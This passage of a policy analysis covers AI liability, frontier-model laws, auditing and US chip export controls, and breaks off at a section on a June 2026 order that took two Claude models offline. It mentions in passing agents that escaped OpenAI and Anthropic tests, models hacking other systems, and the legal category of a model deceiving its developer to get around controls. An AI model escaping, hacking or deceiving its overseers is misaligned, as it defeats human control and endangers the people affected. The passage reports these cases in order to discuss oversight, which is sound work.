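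D may rebut these presumptions, but B holds most of the records that would help, including the tests of the June change. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them access to such information. D might also argue that scientific knowledge was not yet advanced enough to reveal the defect. Germany has kept this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. Courts judge the defence by the most advanced knowledge available, so published research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training would count against D even if nobody at D had read it.

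### Free software and hosts

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Posting code on a public site does not by itself count as commercial, but charging for it does, and so does taking users' personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore exempt, but A's position is less clear. A company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid services may well be acting commercially, since the directive also covers products that companies supply free of charge. Januschewsky, who is about to start testing an app with outside users, suspects that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption. The preamble also describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, change and pass on,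 but many open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what purpose.

If A is exempt, the patient loses only one distant defendant. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so B and D would be liable for flaws in A's weights as if they had made the weights themselves.

Company C, the host, is harder to classify. The directive does not apply to services as such, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot work without it and the manufacturer has agreed to its use. Hosting seems to fit, since the system cannot answer a question without C's machines. The preamble excludes internet access from this rule and does not mention hosting. Even if hosting is a component, C would be liable only if its own service was defective and made the system unsafe, for instance if a storage fault corrupted the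 table of maximum doses. C would not be liable under the directive if its machines correctly ran a bad model.

### Paying for another company's mistake

D may have to pay for a change that B made and that D could neither see nor stop. Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million. D is in Germany and has money, so the patient collects the full amount from D. Like the registered owner of an oil tanker, D pays because the victim can find it. The company that could have prevented the injury is in Singapore and may never hear from the court.

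D can claim money back from B. If German law put 80% of the responsibility on B, D could recover €800,000, and the two could agree on a different split in advance, as long as the agreement did not limit the patient's rights. But D would have to go through the Singaporean courts, which the patient avoided, and if B were bankrupt, D would bear the full €1 million. The directive also lets a small software company, with fewer than 50 staff, have its customer waive the right to recover from it. Freeman and colleagues note that Germany's draft left this rule out because ordinary contract law already allowed such waivers.

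D can also buy insurance, but the directive does not require it to, whereas the oil-spill treaty requires larger tankers to be insured. The directive also forbids caps on liability, which make tanker insurance easier to price. Germany's old law capped a manufacturer's liability for deaths and injuries from one defect at €85 million, and Germany has to remove that cap. The legislators asked the Commission to report by December 2030 on whether insurance is available.

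The reply is good enough for D, which chose B as its supplier, earns money from every sale and can refuse to sell a system whose maker will not share its test results. Making D pay gives it a reason to use that bargaining power before anyone is hurt. The argument is weaker for an authorised representative, which may earn a modest fee for keeping documents and has no control over the product. Representatives will presumably charge more, demand a guarantee from the manufacturer or turn away risky clients. A careless foreign firm that cannot find a representative may sell without one.

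### Harm the directive leaves out

Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has to rely on other laws, which often require proof that somebody was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

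*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. The product liability directive does not cover those stages, because it exempts a company that has neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI and Anthropic could claim this exemption for the agents that escaped from their tests. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, but the Act would provide no compensation to anyone those agents had harmed.

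## American rules that attach to the developer, and who gets audited

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell or use AI in Europe. California's and New York's rules apply to the company that trained the model, and the location of its servers matters little. Neither state requires an outside audit, but in late 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors.

### California's two tiers of developer

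Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Three definitions determine whom SB 53 covers:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
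- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or, in words quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, "initiated the training" of one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controller.

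A company in San Francisco that trains its model on rented chips in Malaysia is therefore covered. A developer in Beijing is also covered on paper, though California would have about as much trouble punishing it as Italy had with DeepSeek.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

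Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The plan must cover models that the company uses only in-house, and the company must send the Office a summary of its in-house risk assessments, normally every three months. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company of this size.

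California relies on what the company chooses to disclose. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the final law requires neither. A large developer only has to explain how it uses outside assessors, and it may redact trade secrets from what it publishes.

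In the hospital example, SB 53 covers none of the four companies. Company A's training run reached 60% of California's threshold, and Company B's modification raises the total to 64%.

### New York's version, and Washington's objections

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It now closely follows California's law, with the same two tiers of developer, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and large developers must also file disclosures with a new state office.

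New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's law has no such limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit could protect New York against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

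The clause makes location matter again for models that a company never sells. If a developer trained a model in Texas and only its staff there used it, New York's law would not apply, but California's law has no such limit. A few engineers working on the model from a Manhattan office would probably be enough to bring it under New York's law. Foreign data centres make no difference under either law once New Yorkers can use the model.

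No federal action has so far overturned either law. The White House has published a National Policy Framework that would override state AI laws, but the AGORA database of AI policy documents lists it as a proposal (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Congress can displace a state law, but a president cannot cancel one by executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that two House members put forward in June. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

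### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The participating companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which host many other companies' models, are not taking part.

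*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord also asks companies to keep their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently reported such hacking.

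The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| What each of the six companies has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
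| A public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

Stan found no date by which the auditors have to finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The auditor would also depend on the company for its fee, as classification societies depend on the owners of the ships they certify. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

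Even so, unlike the state laws, the promise calls for someone outside the company to check whether its controls work, starting while a model is still in training. The European Commission's authority during training is in dispute.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had proposed going further than a hired auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for each leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, and gave the precedent of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

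His reason was that Anthropic's own reports cannot settle the matter, even though they run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote, in a passage that Brittney Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). SB 53 has the same weakness, because developers also write the reports it requires.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with some. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making them part of federal law, alongside compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and wider rules to slow development. The limit might require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

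The table compares how much an outsider can see under each scheme. The last two rows involve some inference, since neither scheme is a law with settled definitions.

| Scheme | What an outsider may see | Foreign sites | Subsidiaries | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Company's own reports; no compulsory audit | Covered | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million | Covered for large developers |
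| RAISE Act | Company's own reports; no compulsory audit | Covered if the model has a link to New York | Much as in California | Covered if the model has a link to New York |
| White House accord | Enough to judge the controls, on terms the company negotiates | Not addressed in Mascellino's account | Not addressed in Mascellino's account | Covered in training; less clear afterwards |
| Amodei's evaluators | Roughly what employees see | Probably covered, if staff can see them | Depends on the agreement | Covered |

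Giving evaluators employee-like access works well for foreign sites. An engineer in San Francisco can usually follow a training run in Malaysia from a laptop, and an evaluator with the same account could too. But companies restrict what most employees can see, so what an evaluator sees depends heavily on which employee's level of access they get. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can presumably also choose its evaluators and send them away.

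Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. Self-interest may well have shaped the plan, but that is a stronger objection to the voluntary commitments than to embedded evaluators, which Amodei wants governments to impose on every leading company, including his own.

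### The case for regulating the company

Bank supervisors examine a banking group as a whole because risks move between its companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make a similar argument for AI. They want the law to cover large developers based on what kind of company they are, instead of covering particular models or uses.

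One objection to computation thresholds is that training computation is a weak measure of danger. SB 1047 would have set its threshold at 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less computation than that. Models of this type also improve when they get more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Counting is also awkward, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computation spent on generating artificial training data, and two states may decide differently. SB 53 partly answers the objection by counting reinforcement learning, but it ignores computation at the time of use.

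They then argue that nobody has found a better property of models to use instead. A law could apply only to models that show dangerous abilities, but experts disagree about how to measure these, and developers would have a reason not to look for them. A federal order of June 2026 suggests a way around the second problem, which is for the government to run the tests. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), agencies must set up a classified process to test models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer then cannot avoid the label by skipping its own tests. Testing is easier for hacking, where a test can show whether an attack works, than for deception.

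Their next premise is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might quietly drop an internal safeguard. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. For example, one might be a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other a weak model that has such knowledge. If a rule required only that each model be tested separately, both could pass.

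Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use are a poor alternative because a customer can seldom detect a flaw that training put into a model. Such rules can also burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. But that bill was very broadly drafted, and some flaws, such as a wrong dose, do show up in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use are justified.

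The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models and that the law has long experience of regulating companies. The paper estimates that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier. It compares an AI developer to a bank, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. The comparison fits closed models better than open-weight ones.

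They conclude from these premises that a law should cover any company whose actual or planned yearly spending on developing general-purpose AI exceeds a set amount, such as $1 billion. Covered companies might have to regularly disclose new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model they train, store or sell, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new. They might also have to hire independent auditors for their riskiest decisions. The law would automatically cover in-house models, and it would cover foreign sites as part of the company's activities.

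SB 53 is a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. A company falls under the law if it trains a model with enough computation, its revenue determines its tier, and many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper published two months before the law passed, described this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

### Split companies, small companies and modifiers

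A group that spends $2.4 billion a year on AI research could try to stay below a $1 billion threshold by dividing the spending equally among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law already deals with this kind of evasion. Courts can hold owners responsible for a sham company, and in bankruptcy they can merge the accounts of related companies. Labour law can treat linked firms as one employer. Banking law presumes common control when one party holds 25% of a class of voting shares, and the Federal Reserve can also find control below that level. Evasion should be easy to spot among so few companies, but proving who controls whom can still take years, as it did with BCCI's secret ownership of an American bank.

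SB 53's definition of a large developer includes the revenue of all affiliates, but its computation threshold does not mention affiliates. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and its sister company adds 5×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the finished model has used 1.2×10^26 and is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26, so on a literal reading neither subsidiary qualifies. A court would probably disregard such an obvious split, but a clause adding up affiliates' computation would remove the doubt.

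Small developers are a harder problem. A start-up with $1.2 billion in investors' money to spend and almost no sales would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, but SB 53 would put it in the lower tier, where it would have to report incidents but not publish a risk plan. A developer that built a dangerous model cheaply could escape both rules. New York narrowed its law further by leaving distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, out of the final version. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, rules for the largest companies will not be enough. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

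The modifier can fall outside SB 53 even when its model is above the compute threshold. Suppose Company A had used 9.8×10^25 operations instead of 6×10^25. Company B's further 4×10^24 would bring the modified model to 1.02×10^26, making it a frontier model under the law. But A stopped short of the threshold, and B used only a small part of the total itself, so neither company would be a frontier developer.

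If A had used 2×10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer and would have to report incidents, but it might know little about B's version. Hochul's agreement with New York lawmakers allowed for this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage that lets a developer's incident report describe the limits of its knowledge when an "unaffiliated third party" has modified the model. The passage therefore does not cover changes made by the developer's own subsidiary. B, which knows what it changed, would have no duty to report.

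Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover a modifier that spent more than $1 billion a year, whatever model it started from. Most modifiers spend far less, so for them Ball and Ramakrishnan would have to rely on other law, which they accept should continue alongside their rule. In the United States, an injured patient could sue B for negligence, but no inspector would have examined B's model beforehand.

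## US chip controls: from where chips go to who uses them

California's law does not cover Company B, but American export controls can still affect B through the machines it rents. US companies design most advanced AI chips, including all the chips disclosed by projects in Richardson and colleagues' study of data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules still apply after a chip leaves the US, so a Malaysian company may need an American licence to sell one to its neighbour. In 2022 BIS looked mainly at the country a chip was going to. By the end of 2026 it also looked at who owned the company using the chip, even if that company only rented it over the internet.

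### Chips bound for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. This was a location test, and companies found two ways around it. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. A Chinese company could also order the restricted chips through a subsidiary in another country.

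The Bureau dealt with both problems in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which many developers were then using to train models, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class.

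To stop purchases through subsidiaries, the Bureau added a headquarters test. A supplier now needed a licence to sell such chips anywhere in the world to a company if the company or its ultimate parent had its head office in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The trade-law bulletin *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the location test stayed in place. A French company, for example, still needed a licence to send H100s to its own office in Shanghai.

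### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with easy terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. It also placed controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, so a developer could have needed a licence to send them to a foreign server.

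Industry and allied governments protested against the diffusion rule. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, so some exporters were unsure whether the test still applied. The Bureau answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that suppliers still needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

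Meanwhile the Bureau had relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau kept the presumption for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

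The January rule also set conditions on remote users of the chips. An applicant had to list any remote users located in China, Russia or six other places, or with an ultimate parent there, and the buyer had to check its customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals about how far it wanted to control chips "beyond the point of shipment".

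### Renting instead of buying

The controls had not covered renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a single H100 but not to rent thousands. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill on remote access through cloud services.

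The Bureau instead used its existing powers to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned company. It does not treat renting out that computing power as an export. The table shows how the three main rules apply to such a company's Malaysian subsidiary.

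| In force from | New reason to require a licence | To buy one H100 | To rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The chip is going to China | No licence | No licence |
| November 2023 | The buyer's ultimate parent is in China | Licence | No licence |
| November 2026 | The data centre serves a company whose ultimate parent is in China | Licence | Licence |

Under American export law, a supplier's "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to learn the facts. Suppliers and data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or through other companies.

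The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips in question. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the threshold can apply to one data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across linked data centres.

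A licence can become necessary years after a sale. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese-owned company more than the threshold, its owner or operator must apply for one. Building the chips into foreign-made servers does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

The Bureau left out commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, because it regards them as a smaller security threat. It also gave data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they were already serving Chinese-owned companies above the threshold.

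A separate part of the rule brings back a location test. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Headquarters can also count in a company's favour, since buyers with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

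The rule also formally cancelled the diffusion rule, including its export classification for model weights. The chip regulations therefore no longer have a category for a closed model's weights, though they still restrict the machines that run the model.

### What 12 million units can do

At 15,800 units each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold, as do the same number of H200s, which calculate at the same speed. Nvidia's newer B200 counts for about 36,000 units, so roughly 330 are enough. The 760 H100s fit into 95 standard servers, which draw about a megawatt, a tiny fraction of Johor's contracted data-centre capacity.

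A small cluster can still modify a large model within months. Company B used 4×10^24 operations to modify A's model. If the chips average 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s do about 3×10^17 operations a second and would take about five months to make the same modification. They would need a little over a year for 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and more than six years for the 6×10^25 operations of A's original training run.

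The AI Act counts the total computation that goes into a model, whereas the chip rule counts how much computing power a customer can use at one time. A customer can therefore stay below the American threshold by renting less computing power for longer. This is a weakness if the aim is to control what someone eventually builds, but it matters less if the aim is to slow Chinese developers, because a model that takes six years to train is out of date long before it is finished.

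The rule's effect also depends on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese-owned customer of a data centre separately or to all of them together. The rule's introduction is unclear on this, referring to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. If the customers count together, two that each rent 400 H100s would bring a data centre over the threshold.

### If Company B has a Chinese parent

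Suppose B belongs to a company in Shanghai and rents 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million units, from Company C in Malaysia. If B was already renting them before 19 November 2026, C must have a licence by 17 February 2027 or it may "face future export restrictions". C would probably fear losing its supply of new American chips more than a fine, since a data centre that cannot replace its chips loses customers within a few years. This gives the US leverage over C similar to what port inspectors have over shipowners.

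If B signs the contract now, C needs the licence before it provides the service, even if it lawfully bought the chips for someone else. C's suppliers also need one for any chips they know C will use for B. Unless C has an American parent, they need a licence to ship chips to Malaysia whoever C's customers are. An American parent would not remove the need for a licence to serve B, because that requirement depends on who owns B.

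If B cut its order to 750 chips, or 11.85 million units, C would no longer need a licence to serve it, provided C had no other Chinese-owned customers counting towards the total. But if B bought 750 chips and put them in C's building, its supplier would need a licence for every one, and the Bureau would presume that it should refuse. The distinction makes some sense, because C can disconnect a customer who rents its chips but cannot easily take away machines that B owns.

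The duties fall on C and its suppliers, although B runs and modifies the model. They also do not depend on what the model does. If C had to turn B away, the German hospitals would lose their service even if its advice was excellent. The exemption for recommender systems would probably not help, because the Bureau wrote it with shops and social media in mind. If B had no Chinese parent, C could go on serving it even if the advice was dangerous. A patient who received a wrong dose could not claim anything under the chip rule.

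The rule also differs from the June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline, because the Bureau puts pressure on C's chip supply and leaves C to end the service.

### The host as checkpoint

The Bureau had already begun to rely on hosts in October 2024, when it issued *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). This let foreign data centres apply for a vetted status so that suppliers could ship to them without a new licence each time. The November 2026 rule is less voluntary because it makes hosts responsible for knowing their customers.

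Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, had proposed a wider version of this. They argue that a government which cannot see inside AI companies should give duties to the companies that supply them with computing power. There are far fewer of these suppliers, and governments already use private firms in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding, and banks keep records to detect money laundering. The paper describes four roles, which in the hospital example would fall to C:

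- as a securer, C protects B's weights and data against theft
- as a record-keeper, C notes who used how much computing power
- as a verifier, C checks B's identity and some of what B reports about its work
- as an enforcer, C limits or cuts off B's access if B breaks the rules

C could do much of this with information it already has. A host has billing records and can see basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think a host could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computation the customer has used. C's records could help the European Commission check whether B crossed the AI Act's one-third threshold.

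C could not tell from the same records which data B trained on or whether B had tested the modified model. C would need access to B's code and data to find out, and most customers would refuse to give it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, a host can measure the size of a modification but cannot tell whether it removed the model's safeguards.

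The November 2026 rule requires hosts to know who owns their customers, which is not the kind of information they are best placed to have. Hardware measurements can't reveal ownership, so C has to read company registers, contracts and shareholder lists. Because the rule exempts recommender systems, C may also have to find out whether a Chinese-owned shop is using C's chips to suggest shoes or to run a chatbot. Two kinds of everyday use are harder to tell apart than training and everyday use, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers may disguise their work.

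How much a host knows also depends on the services it provides. A host that supplies only space and power may have to estimate a customer's computing from the electricity bill. A developer with its own data centre has no independent host. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to a company's internal computing too, but the developer would then be checking itself.

### Front companies and split orders

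B could hide its use of the chips by having a Dubai company with no Chinese shareholders rent them and pass the access on. The rule would still apply, because it covers computing power that a data centre provides to "or for" a Chinese-owned company, directly or indirectly. But C would see only a customer in Dubai that pays its bills. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centres will have to audit their clients' ownership to find such shells. The Federal Reserve has far more power to investigate than a data centre does, yet it missed BCCI's secret purchase of a Washington bank.

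A headquarters test can also give the wrong answer when ownership is clear. It covers a Singaporean company even if its Chinese parent plays no part in running it, and it may miss a company that moved its head office from Shanghai to Singapore but kept its engineers and managers in Shanghai. A control test would handle both cases better, but C would have to find out who makes a customer's decisions, which is harder than finding out who owns the customer.

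Splitting an order is simpler than hiding an owner. B could rent 750 H100s from each of four unconnected hosts, none of which would see the other contracts, and have 3,000 chips, almost four times the threshold. This would suit a company that runs a finished model, because separate copies can answer questions independently. It would suit large-scale training less well, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and a network fast enough for that could turn the four sites into linked data centres.

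A government could detect orders split among several hosts by combining records from every host, which is one reason Heim and colleagues want hosts to keep them. But some hosts may be in countries that do not take part, and the customers with the most to hide would move there. The American rule reduces this problem because it applies to the chips in every country, though the Bureau still has to find out who is using them.

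Washington can also blacklist individual companies. On 24 November 2026 it added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. A blacklist works wherever a company has its headquarters, and a host only has to check customers' names against it. But a blacklisted company's owners can start another company under a new name, much as the owners of shadow-fleet tankers rename their ships.

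### Malaysian landlords and American rules

The rule gives an American agency a say over which tenants a Malaysian data centre may accept, although Malaysia did not vote on it. The Bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licences.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres on 18 November to comply with the US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the Megaspeed listing, his ministry had the national investment agency tell operators not to host, lease space to or otherwise serve the seven companies. Singapore was studying the rule, and Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes its government as saying it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries'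 laws. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained, however, that American investigators had done little to help with its own chip inquiry, Garekar writes.

The better argument for the rule is that, without it, any Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement for direct sales by renting chips in a neighbouring country. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau's press release, gives preventing this as the rule's purpose. Washington also argues that it is setting terms for its own technology, which nobody has to buy. That is formally true, but a data centre that wants to compete in AI has few other suppliers.

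The burden falls mainly on hosts outside the United States. Garekar expects two tiers in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Bureau has some reason to treat the two groups differently, since American courts can order an American parent to account for its chips. But the arrangement gives American companies a commercial advantage, since a local host with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence that its American competitor does not need.

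Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports. A property consultant in Johor told him that investors had become more selective but had not left. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-east Asia might never be built. Some of that capacity was speculative anyway, because operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price.

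### Services that were already running

Morrison Foerster objects that the Bureau made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier services to Chinese-owned companies had been legal. Under two official opinions, selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and Garekar writes that supplying Chinese technology companies this way was not illegal before the new rule. A host that relied on those opinions has good reason to complain if the Bureau now treats its past business as a violation.

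The 2023 rule covered chips destined for Chinese-owned companies, which may give the Bureau an answer in some cases. A host was arguably buying on a Chinese client's behalf if it bought an entire cluster for that client alone, and the client chose the machines and paid for them in advance. The argument is much weaker for a host that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to a Chinese customer.

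A host in this position that applies for a licence will probably have to tell the Bureau which Chinese companies it has been serving, and the Bureau might use that against it. If the host says nothing and keeps serving them, it risks its future chip supply, and if it ends the contract, it may have to compensate the customer. The Bureau may also have trouble clarifying the rule, because its press release describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress could change the rules again, because lawmakers want to put more export controls into the annual defence bill, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. Public comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the hosts' deadline, so many hosts will have to decide before they know whether the Bureau will change anything.

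## The US order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, five months before the new chip rule, the US Commerce Department used export law directly against an AI developer. It ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to keep its two newest models from every foreign national. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

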